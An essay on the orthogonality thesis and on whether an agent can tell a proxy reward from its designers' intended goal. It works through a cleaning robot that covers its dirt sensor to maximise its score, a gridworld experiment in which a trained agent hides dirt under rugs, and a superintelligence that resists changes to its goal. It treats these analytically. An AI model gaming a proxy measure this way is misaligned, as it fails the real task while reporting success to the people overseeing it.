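# Whether intelligence fixes an agent's goals, and whether an agent can tell a proxy goal from the intended one

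## Two questions about intelligence and goals

Philosophers have long disagreed over whether an agent's intelligence and its goals are completely independent, or whether a mind that reasoned well enough would end up wanting particular things. The dispute now has practical importance because engineers build artificial agents and try to choose their goals. One question is whether skill at reaching goals limits which goals an agent can have. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, small exceptions aside, it does not. When an agent's goal is a measurement that stands in for what its designers want, a second question is whether the agent can tell the two apart.

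A cleaning robot illustrates both questions. A dirt sensor pointed at the floor produces a cleanliness score, X, which is the robot's reward. The floor's actual cleanliness is Y. Both run from 0 to 1. The robot has three actions. If it does nothing, X and Y are both 0. If it sweeps, both are 0.8. If it covers the sensor, X is 1 and Y is 0. The designers want a high Y but reward the robot for X, and the two differ only when the robot covers the sensor.

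Russell and Norvig (1995) described a version of this robot in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. Their vacuuming agent is scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up. They warned in a footnote that some clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up again. The owner really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a robot that cleans an office and is rewarded for seeing no messes. It might cover the messes with something opaque or close its eyes. They explained that designers use such rewards because a robot can confirm the state of the office only through imperfect perceptions, so no perfect measure of the task is available.

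Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a similar case. The robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and one disposal bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or it can throw a rug over the dirt. Its reward counts the cells that a crude sensor does not register as dirty. A separate tally, which the robot never receives, counts the loads of dirt that reach the bin. After 500 practice runs, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor's count, where a robot that never moved would score 20. It had put rugs over two patches of dirt, and its tally was 0. Osei built the loophole on purpose and trained on a single small map, so the result is little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. It does show that a very simple learner, with no grand plans, can score well on a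 proxy while failing at the intended goal.

### The basic terms

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The definition is deliberately broad and includes even a clock, as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing. The cleaning robot perceives through its dirt sensor and acts through its brushes and whatever part it uses to pull a cloth over the sensor.

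An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If the robot's final goal is a high X, sweeping is at most an instrumental goal, and the clean floor is a by-product. Sweeping yields an X of 0.8, and the robot has reason to drop it if another action yields more. If the robot's final goal is instead a high Y, the sensor is useful as a source of information about the floor, so keeping it uncovered becomes an instrumental goal.

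A utility function represents a goal by assigning each outcome a number, so that an agent can compare how much better one outcome is than another. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes it as an internalisation of the performance measure, the outside standard by which designers judge the agent. If the two agree, an agent that maximises its utility also does well by the designers' standard. If the robot's utility function is X and the designers judge by Y, the two rate covering the sensor differently.

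The exact utilities matter once actions have uncertain results. If the cloth in the example sometimes slipped off and left X at 0, a robot with utility X would compare a certain 0.8 from sweeping with a probability *p* of getting 1 from covering, which is worth *p* on average. It would sweep while *p* was below 0.8. If practice with the cloth raised *p* to 0.9, it would stop sweeping. Its goal would be the same, but its greater skill would leave the floor dirtier.

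The reward signal is the number an agent receives as feedback, here the reading X. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, training adjusts the agent's behaviour to bring in more reward. Whether the trained agent wants reward is a separate question about what training produced. A robot trained on X could end up pursuing X, Y, or the motion of its own brushes. It might also have no inner representation of a goal. For example, one vacuuming agent in the later edition of Russell and Norvig's chapter follows a rule to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Under the right conditions, it does as well as any agent could. The robot in the running example has X as its final goal, except in variants of the example.

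The target, Y, is the quantity the designers want to increase, and the proxy, X, is the measure that stands in for it in the agent's reward or goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) use a house-cleaning robot to show when a rough proxy does damage. In their example, cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. A proxy that counts every room equally ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, 2 to 1, but the true values rank the kitchen higher, 3 to 2.5. Skalse and colleagues look for reversals like this, in which the proxy and the true reward rank two courses of action in opposite orders.

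Following standard advice would have prevented this. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* recommends measuring success by the state of the environment rather than the state of the agent, because an agent that judges its own performance could get a perfect score by deluding itself. X is a reading on the robot's own equipment, so using it goes against this advice. But the advice is hard to follow because, as Amodei and colleagues explained, something has to measure the floor, and anything that does is another sensor.

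### Intelligence and optimisation power

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" in a deliberately narrow sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The robot uses prediction when it works out what the sensor will read with a cloth over it, planning when it arranges to fetch the cloth, and means-ends reasoning when it picks covering over sweeping because 1 is more than 0.8. The definition doesn't address whether a high reading over a filthy floor is worth having. In everyday speech, someone might call the robot stupid, because the everyday word also involves a judgement about goals.

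AI researchers have tended to use the word in much the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Their formula does not specify the goals either.

Defining intelligence as instrumental skill separates it from goals, so that one can ask how the two are related. The definition does not establish the orthogonality thesis, because instrumental skill could still, in fact, bring particular goals with it. For instance, perhaps nobody could become a superb predictor without learning things that changed what they wanted.

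Yudkowsky also proposed measuring how much an agent achieves in bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts with a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and the probability of each if nothing were steering. The total probability of all outcomes at least as good as the one that happened is *p*, the chance of doing that well by luck. The optimisation power is log₂(1/*p*) bits, so each additional bit means that *p* is half as large.

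Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes, all equally likely by default. An agent that reliably reaches the best one achieves 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Reliably reaching the second best counts as 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good. Reliability matters because a single good outcome may be a fluke. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, rates an action by its average score over its possible outcomes. An action that gives the best outcome (10 bits) half the time and the worst (0 bits) otherwise averages 5 bits.

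The measure presupposes an ordering of outcomes, and it says nothing about which ordering to use. The robot shows how much hangs on that. Assume that an unguided robot would take each of its three actions equally often:

| Action | X | Y | Bits, ranking by X | Bits, ranking by Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Cover the sensor | 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

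Covering the sensor is the robot's most powerful action if outcomes are ranked by X, but it has no optimising power if they are ranked by Y, because every available outcome is at least as good as a dirty floor. Calling the robot a strong optimiser is therefore incomplete without saying what it is optimising for.

If we could choose any ordering of outcomes, we could even find optimisation where there is none. If we flipped a coin 30 times and then ranked the resulting sequence above every other, the coin would count as having exerted 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky addressed this problem by arguing that attributing a preference to a mind is worthwhile only if knowing what the mind wants, and how powerful it is, lets us describe future events more briefly than we otherwise could. The coin fails this test because its supposed preference for that one sequence doesn't help us describe the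 next 30 flips.

There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the numbers. They depend on the default probabilities. If an unguided robot bumped a cloth over its sensor half the time, covering would be worth only 1 bit by X. The ranking also ignores how far apart outcomes are, so a robot that swept to 0.81 would get the same bits as one that swept to 0.99. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by adding utilities, but doesn't reach a version that satisfies its authors. Yudkowsky concedes that for most real problems nobody can calculate the exact figure.

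Bits are also not the same thing as intelligence. A commenter on the 2023 review imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the bits differ enormously. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires efficiency and breadth, and pressing one lucky button would not meet those requirements. For the questions here, the unit is mainly useful because anyone who uses it to describe a powerful agent has to state the ordering of outcomes.

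### How the two questions connect

If intelligence did fix goals, a robot that started out pursuing X might come to pursue Y without help once it was intelligent enough, and its designers could then get by with a poor sensor. But this would happen only if the goals that come with intelligence included Y, or at least some willingness to do what the designers intended. Denying orthogonality isn't enough to establish that. A robot that reasoned its way to the moral truth, if there is one, could conclude that other things mattered more than cleaning the floor.

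If intelligence does not fix goals, becoming more intelligent gives the robot better ways to raise X. It may also learn a great deal about Y. For example, any decent predictor would work out that the floor under a covered sensor is still dirty. But to a robot that cares only about X, this fact matters only if it affects the score, as it would if the designers inspected the floor and took the cloth away.

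Bostrom (2003) described this separation of knowing from wanting in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, nine years before *The Superintelligent Will*. He allowed that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. Its designers would still specify its original motivations. The same paper describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists every attempt to change that goal. Defenders and critics of orthogonality disagree about whether such intelligence can really be combined with such a goal. If it can, an agent could understand very well what its designers wanted and still not pursue it.

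The outcome would then depend on which goal the robot holds and whether that goal involves Y. Osei's simulation illustrates this on a small scale. A second robot with the same network design trained on the same sensor count, minus a penalty of 2 for each patch of dirt it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying when time ran out. It matched the first robot's sensor score of 23, but it used no rugs and put two loads of dirt in the bin. The comparison isn't clean, because the second robot also had 800 practice runs instead of 500 and learned partly from recorded examples of honest cleaning. Still, Osei did not give it a larger network or a better planner, and the largest changes were to how it was scored and what examples it saw.

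If a robot has Y among its final goals, discovering that X and Y differ is useful to it, because it can then remove the cloth and go back to sweeping. A robot whose only final goal is X can make the same discovery and leave the cloth in place. So whether an agent can "recognise" the difference depends on whether "recognise" means having a concept of a clean floor, having evidence that the score no longer matches the state of the floor, or treating that mismatch as a reason to act.

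## What the orthogonality thesis says and does not say

Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He meant that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a robot that wants a high sensor reading could be a clumsy machine that occasionally knocks a cloth over its sensor, or it could be much cleverer than its designers. A robot that wants a clean floor could also have either level of intelligence.

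Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A complex goal takes up memory, so a very unintelligent system may not have room for one. An agent may also have to connect a goal to its decision-making before the goal counts as its own, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A detailed description of a clean floor is not a robot's goal if it sits in a file that never affects what the robot does. A mind that can modify itself may also not keep its original combination of intelligence and goals. For example, an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

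Bostrom wrote that an agent's memory and processing capacity constrain its goals weakly. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) objects that they constrain them strongly. That may well be right for any particular machine, but the thesis concerns all possible agents, including ones with more memory. Limits on memory and processing also mostly rule out stupid agents with elaborate goals, which are not the agents people worry about.

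Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, wrote that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less efficient is unlikely to become or stay highly intelligent, and the same is true of an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Other goals are too complicated to use. An agent that needed five planets' worth of material to write down its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal was, would hardly get anything done. Armstrong therefore defended a restricted thesis that excludes goals of crippling complexity and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

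### Versions of different strength

Even with those exceptions, people use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. In the table below, a goal is tractable if an agent could feasibly work out how to pursue it.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | For almost any goal, some possible mind has it, though that mind may be feeble or defective | An ordinary goal that no mind at all could have |
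| Weak | For any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it, however intelligent we require the agent to be | A tractable goal that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Strong | Such an agent needs no extra complexity and suffers no loss of efficiency | A tractable goal that makes an agent less capable when it wants the goal for its own sake |
| Bold | Among the agents people will build, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated | A reliable statistical link between how capable those agents are and what they want |

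The weak and strong versions come from *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. The revision history of the Alignment Forum's copy shows Yudkowsky as its main editor. He explains the strong version by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. According to the strong version, an agent that simply wanted paperclips could make them at least as well as those people, or as a superintelligence working for the same pay.

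That could turn out to be false. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and that blind spot also made it a worse planner. The paid superintelligence would need no blind spot, so it would make more paperclips. Yudkowsky also doesn't let defenders protect the thesis by counting the difficulty of *keeping* a goal as part of the difficulty of the goal itself. If agents that wanted paperclips had trouble preserving that goal or passing it on to their successors, while agents that were nice to all sapient life did not, that would count against the thesis.

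The claim that a mind could want paperclips at all, which Arbital calls "ultraweak", is much easier to defend. There are so many possible minds that some presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but we would still expect those minds to be bad at anything involving arithmetic. If wanting paperclips were a similar handicap, minds that wanted them would still be possible, but the strong version would be false. The weak version would be false too if the handicap limited how intelligent such minds could be.

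In the comments on Arbital's article, Yudkowsky suggested that the strong version holds if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who doubts that efficiency is independent of goals, had assumed a stricter standard, under which any efficiency gap must shrink towards nothing as agents become more sophisticated.

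Other writers use the same labels differently. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) defines the strong thesis as the claim that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, and the weak thesis as the claim that each pairing is possible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples depend on the agent's environment, so they count only against this strong thesis. Bostrom had already described such an environment, in which other agents can read an agent's goals and will trade only with those they trust. The agent may then do better by adopting a new final goal of keeping its promises.

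The bold version, unlike the weak one, is about the agents people actually build. Suppose engineers build 50 crude robots and 50 very capable ones. Ten of the crude robots and 40 of the capable ones want a clean floor, and the rest want a high sensor reading. The bold version is false here, because a robot's intelligence is a good guide to its goal. The weak version is unaffected, and the ten capable robots that want a high reading are examples of the combination it allows.

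Now suppose that all 100 robots want a clean floor. Intelligence and goals are uncorrelated because the goals don't vary, yet none of the robots has a bad goal. So even the bold version, taken alone, would not make bad goals likely. To show that they are likely, we would also need to know something about how builders end up giving a robot one goal rather than another.

The image of a graph also fails here. Cooper (2022) points out in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* that goals have no natural order, so it isn't clear what the second axis would measure. To look for a correlation between intelligence and goals, we first have to choose a measure, such as how closely an agent's goal matches what its designers want. Cooper also distinguishes correlation from convergence, in which goals become more predictable as intelligence rises.

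Someone can reject orthogonality without believing that all intelligent agents end up with the same goal. Armstrong noted that the thesis would be false if there were large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers an agent that revises its final goal over time and asks where the process could stop. If orthogonality is true, it could stop almost anywhere. If an objective morality draws in every superintelligence, there is only one stopping point. There could also be a moderate number of stopping points, and designers would then have to find a good one and start the agent close enough to be drawn towards it.

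### Hard goals

Yudkowsky's article includes some goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time. The aliens could offer any sum of money for this and nobody could collect it. Because the goal is not tractable, it is not a counterexample to the weak version of the thesis.

It's less clear that no agent could *have* such a goal, and Armstrong thinks one could. An agent might set out to disprove a basic rule of logic, and would soon realise that this meant proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) also allows for optimisers that pursue impossible states of the world. These views are compatible with Yudkowsky's if we separate having a goal from being able to achieve it. Every available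 outcome fails the apple goal equally, so the agent's optimisation power is 0 bits whatever it does, and greater intelligence would not help.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples involves a hash function, which turns data into a string of fixed length and scrambles it so thoroughly that a tiny change in the data gives an unrelated result. The goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digital description of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. SHA-512 produces strings of 512 bits, so if its outputs are effectively random, a given state has a 1 in 2⁵¹² chance of producing 0. An agent that could reliably bring about a 0 would be exerting 512 bits of optimisation. The goal is not contradictory, but nobody knows how to do better than luck, and the aliens' money wouldn't change that. The task would be equally hard for an agent that wanted the result and an agent that was paid for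 it. The strong version is only the claim that wanting the result would add no further difficulty.

A goal can also specify an agent's reasons for acting. Yudkowsky imagines the goal of making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. An agent that values paperclips for their own sake violates this goal however many it makes. Similarly, a robot with no sense of duty could not achieve the goal of cleaning the floor out of a sense of duty. Yudkowsky accepts such goals as an exception, and claims orthogonality only for goals that concern results and leave open how the agent thinks.

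With enough exceptions of this kind, the thesis might become empty. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal...*, a comment on the Arbital article, Geraschenko (2016) raised the problem of circular preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Defenders of orthogonality had told him that these don't count as goals, and he suspected that a better understanding of intelligence would exclude many more. If "goals" just means whatever powerful agents can want, the thesis is true by definition.

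Yudkowsky replied that nothing important depends on circular preferences. Without them, he said, friendly AIs and paperclip maximisers are both still possible, and every argument he knew of that relies on orthogonality still works. This is a good answer to the example, but it doesn't show that the list of exceptions is complete. Geraschenko expected theorems showing that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. Such a theorem would weaken the thesis only if it ruled out some tractable goal about results, such as making paperclips, and not just contradictory or circular goals.

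### What the thesis leaves open

The strong version of the thesis can be true even if a particular design works with only some goals, because it requires only that each goal have at least one suitable agent. For example, Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its own sensory data. Russell and Norvig's rule-following vacuuming agent is also limited, because it has no part where an engineer could insert a different goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where we can construct an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where one agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Bostrom's thesis does not require orthogonality at runtime.

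A goal may also be possible but very hard to give to an agent. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that people who knew how to build a superintelligence could easily give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point and adds that any method of growing AIs will instil some preferences more easily than others. Similarly, *Informal Safety Guarantees* notes that a species that worked towards its own extinction is possible, but natural selection would be unlikely to produce one.

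Yudkowsky's article lists some practical claims as separate refinements of the thesis. One is that humans have varied enough methods to produce both AIs with good values and AIs without them. A stronger claim is that at least one feasible method would let the builders choose any goal. Neither claim follows just because suitable agents exist somewhere among all possible designs. The thesis is also neutral between good and bad goals. It implies that an AI can be nice, and also that an intelligent AI can fail to be.

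The orthogonality thesis does not rule out objective morality. Bostrom argued that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could excel at prediction and planning but lack something else needed to understand them fully. Yudkowsky describes orthogonality as a claim about which agents can exist and says that it does not imply moral relativism. The thesis does conflict with the view that knowing what is right must motivate every being that knows it. A paperclip maximiser that knew all about human morality and ignored it would be a counterexample.

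The orthogonality thesis does not imply that agents are unpredictable. Even if an agent's intelligence is a poor guide to its goals, its origins might be a very good one. Bostrom suggested predicting an agent's goals from what its designers intended, if they were competent, or from the human brain it was copied from, if there was one.

### Whether defenders switch between versions

Several critics have complained that people defend a modest version of the thesis but then rely on a bold one. Geraschenko said that orthogonality was "true-but-useless" when people defended it and "useful-but-implausible" when they relied on it, and that they might not notice the switch. Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher, made a related complaint in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, writing that formal arguments for the possibility of terrible outcomes "are often informally discussed as if they demonstrated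 the likelihood".

Cooper developed the charge at greatest length, in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. Cooper calls the switch a "motte and bailey", after a castle with a fortified mound (the motte) and a courtyard that is pleasant to occupy but hard to defend (the bailey). The motte is the claim that high intelligence can in theory go with almost any motivation. The more plausible of the two baileys is that there's a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The other is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so AI is extremely unlikely to have goals compatible with human ones.

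Part of Cooper's evidence is the word "orthogonal", which many people who know some statistics take to mean "uncorrelated". Cooper also polled readers. In one poll, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the change in results suggests that the wording mattered a great deal. The polls are weak evidence of how many people held the bold version, but they show how easily people can confuse it with the claim about theoretical possibility.

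Bostrom's definition is a modest claim about "possible agents" and what could happen "in principle", and his footnote separates possibility from practical ease. In *Superintelligence*, he used the thesis to warn that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share our final values. That warning is not an estimate of the odds. Some of his language is looser. *The Superintelligent Will* refers to "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis", and a reader could easily take "independence" in its statistical sense. Bostrom also wrote that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is a claim about what people are likely to build, and it needs separate evidence.

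Armstrong's paper also mixes a stronger claim with a weaker one. Its abstract presents Bostrom's idea as the claim that goals and intelligence are "independent of each other", but its advice to AI designers is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Cooper objected to another of Armstrong's phrases, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, because it could suggest that all goals are about equally likely. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* that this is not what "constraint" means. Byrnes is right about the word, since a law that lets people paint their houses any colour puts no constraint on their choice, even if few of them choose purple.

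In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky says clearly that orthogonality is about which designs are possible, not which ones researchers will want to build. His exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan is less clear on this point. Yudkowsky had laid out an argument and asked Caplan which step he denied. The first step was orthogonality, including the claim that "AIs are not automatically nice". The next steps were that AIs with very different goals would still seek resources and control, and that they might become much more capable very quickly. Yudkowsky concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem because AI would do harmful things "by default".

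Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is. He thought the argument needed a different premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Yudkowsky, commenting on Caplan's similar complaint about the speed of progress, agreed that "only probabilities matter". He then asked whether Caplan thought AIs as un-nice as a paperclip maximiser were improbable unless governments made them on purpose.

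Caplan had found a real gap. The steps explain why an AI with a goal like making paperclips would be dangerous, but not how likely an AI is to have such a goal, and the words "by default" stand in for the missing premise. A commenter on Cooper's essay cited this argument as an example of the switch. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had immediately gone on to give further reasons why the problem might be hard, which the first commenter had not seen. By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were treating the two issues separately. In the book's supplement, they argue that current training methods favour weird, unintended preferences, and they say that this point is unrelated to the orthogonality thesis.

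Byrnes's main reply to Cooper was that the modest version is the thesis, and that it is one small part of the case for worrying about AI. The case also needs arguments about how proxies fail, how training can produce unintended goals, and why agents with different goals would seek similar resources. He doubted that many people thought orthogonality was enough. He accepted something like "no statistical relationship" across all possible intelligent algorithms, but he thought it much less likely that the algorithms programmers will actually write would end up with a goal chosen at random.

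Cooper answered that the essay was about non-experts deciding where to donate or what career to pursue, and made no claim about what experts believe. Two readers gave this some support. One had thought until then that orthogonality was the main reason researchers were concerned. The other had never separated "no known law" from "near-0 statistical correlation", and had leaned towards the latter because the word suggested orthogonal vectors. Other commenters said the modest version is still useful against the common belief that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be kind. It is enough because anyone who relies on intelligence to guarantee kindness needs the two to go together without exception.

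Cooper seems to be right that readers confused the versions and that some of the early wording encouraged it. There is much less evidence that Bostrom or Yudkowsky relied on the bold version. Recent papers still word the thesis differently. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) states it as the claim that intelligence and goals are "logically independent". This is the modest version, because two things can be logically independent and still correlated, as people's height and weight are. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) calls them "largely independent", which could mean either version.

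Critics can also confuse the versions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. The paper then defines orthogonality as the claim that an intelligent agent could "in theory" pursue any goal. It objects that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may be a good reason to expect certain goals in evolved minds, but refuting the modest version would require showing that no other kind of intelligent mind is possible.

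## Arguments that any goal can be paired with any intelligence

Arguments for orthogonality differ in how much they would establish. Some, if they work, support the strong version of the thesis. Others show only that some odd mind is possible, and that mind might not be very intelligent. A useful way to tell them apart is to replace the goal in the argument with something that would obviously be a handicap. If the reasoning still works, the argument proves too much.

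Arbital's article on the orthogonality thesis tests arguments for the thesis by applying them to minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. If an argument works just as well for those minds, it can't show that a paperclip maximiser would be a good engineer. The circular preferences that Geraschenko raised provide another test. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It would then have C again and three fewer pennies.

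### Hume on reason and goals

The oldest of the arguments comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asked what reason contributes to a decision. He thought it could work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will pay a debt, and the total would be of no interest to someone who didn't care about the debt. In the same way, knowing that one thing causes another has no influence on a person who is indifferent to both. In steps, the argument runs:

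1. Reason discovers truths about how ideas relate to each other or about what causes what.
2. Such a discovery moves an agent only if it bears on something the agent already wants or fears.
3. A want, unlike a belief, doesn't represent anything, so it cannot be false.
4. Therefore reasoning alone can neither give an agent a final goal nor show that its final goal is mistaken.

Hume allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief about what exists, or when someone acting on it chooses means that won't work, but he thought the fault in both cases lay in the belief. If the cleaning robot planned to cover its sensor with a cloth and then learned that the cloth was transparent, it would drop the plan, but its goal would still be a high reading. Hume also said it was "not contrary to reason" to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger.

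Hume thought that some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reason, which is why reason often seems to set our goals. On this account, someone who feels sure that any intelligent being would see the point of kindness may be feeling a calm passion of their own.

Hume comes close to the orthogonality thesis itself in a later chapter of the *Treatise*, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, where he writes, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He argues that anyone who believes moral laws bind every rational mind must show a link between those laws and the will, and that the link must hold in every well-disposed mind, however much such minds differ in other ways. Hume thought nobody could show this by reasoning alone, because we learn what causes what only from experience.

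The same chapter contains his remark about "is" and "ought". He noticed that writers on morality make statements about what is the case and then suddenly start making statements about what ought to be. An "ought" expresses a new relation, so they need to explain how it follows. For example, "the robot ought to sweep" does not follow from "the floor is dirty" unless we add a premise like "it is better for floors to be clean".

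Yudkowsky builds on a weaker claim than Hume's. Even if someone could derive an "ought" from an "is", we could still answer many factual questions without a view about what is better, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce, or which plan would produce the most. An agent that carries out whichever plan would produce the most paperclips needs no opinion on whether paperclips are worthwhile.

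Arbital's article acknowledges a gap in this argument. An efficient agent also has to decide which experiments to run and what to think about, and that takes some ranking of what matters. Yudkowsky fills the gap with instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give agents reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A paperclip maximiser with no curiosity would still study electromagnetism if it saw that this would lead to more paperclips.

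If Hume was right, intelligence alone could not make an agent give up a strange goal, which supports the weak version of the thesis against one important objection. Bostrom made this argument, but also argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Even if some beliefs, such as moral ones, can motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might be highly intelligent without holding those beliefs. Engineers might also build a system so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

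In a crude version of the Humean argument, something inside a mind causes it to rank curing cancer above making paperclips, so a mind with different internal causes would rank them differently. This version fails because, as Arbital's article points out, every step is equally true of the judgement that 2 + 2 = 4, and a mind with different internal causes could judge that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky's better version avoids this problem because rankings, unlike beliefs about sums, do not affect predictions. A robot that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would put two screws in a tray, add two more and then reach for a fifth that wasn't there. Changing how it ranked outcomes would cause no such mistake.

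Circular preferences are a harder case for Hume. They don't represent anything either, so by his reasoning they are not contrary to reason, but an agent that trades on them can lose money. A goal may therefore make an agent less capable even if it is not contrary to reason in Hume's sense.

### The number of possible minds

Bostrom describes a space of all possible minds in which humans form one small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in this space, however different they seem to us, because their brains had the same layers of the same kinds of cell. Our intuitions about what any mind would want come from the minds in this cluster. To illustrate this, Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably found the woman attractive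 and did not consider whether a giant insect would.

Arbital's article supposes that it takes a million bits to specify a mind, which gives 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds. The claim that none of them wants paperclips would be false if even one did, so it has that many chances to be false. The same reasoning applies to other goals, so for almost any goal we can name, some possible mind probably has it.

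The same reasoning applies equally well to minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 or have circular preferences, so at best it supports only the claim that a mind with a given goal is possible. A large number of possible minds doesn't strictly guarantee even that. Geraschenko compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. No whole number has two, even though there are infinitely many of them.

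Yudkowsky agreed that the argument doesn't settle the question, but thought it worth making because it discourages people from treating AI as a single new species and asking what it wants. Some critics accept the conclusion. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) concedes "entirely" that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists among possible minds, and disputes only whether realistic training and competition would produce one.

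### Swapping the utility function

A more specific argument starts from a rule for making decisions. The agent has a world model, which gives the probability P(*o* | π) of each outcome *o* if the agent follows a policy π. It also has a utility function, U. The rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected U, where

E[U | π] = Σ P(*o* | π) × U(*o*)

and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The world model and the utility function are separate parts of the rule, so designers can change U and leave everything else alone.

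Suppose the cleaning robot follows this rule, and has practised until the cloth stays on its sensor nine times in ten.

| Policy | What the world model predicts | Expected X | Expected Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Dirty floor, working sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep | Mostly clean floor, working sensor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the sensor | Dirty floor, sensor covered with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

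The robot with U = X covers the sensor because that scores best, at 0.9, while the robot with U = Y sweeps because that scores best, at 0.8. Both robots have the same world model and differ only in U.

According to this argument, the world model and the search through policies determine how capable an agent of this kind is, and neither depends on U. If so, designers could pair any U with any level of capability. Armstrong wrote that the thesis is "trivially true" for such agents.

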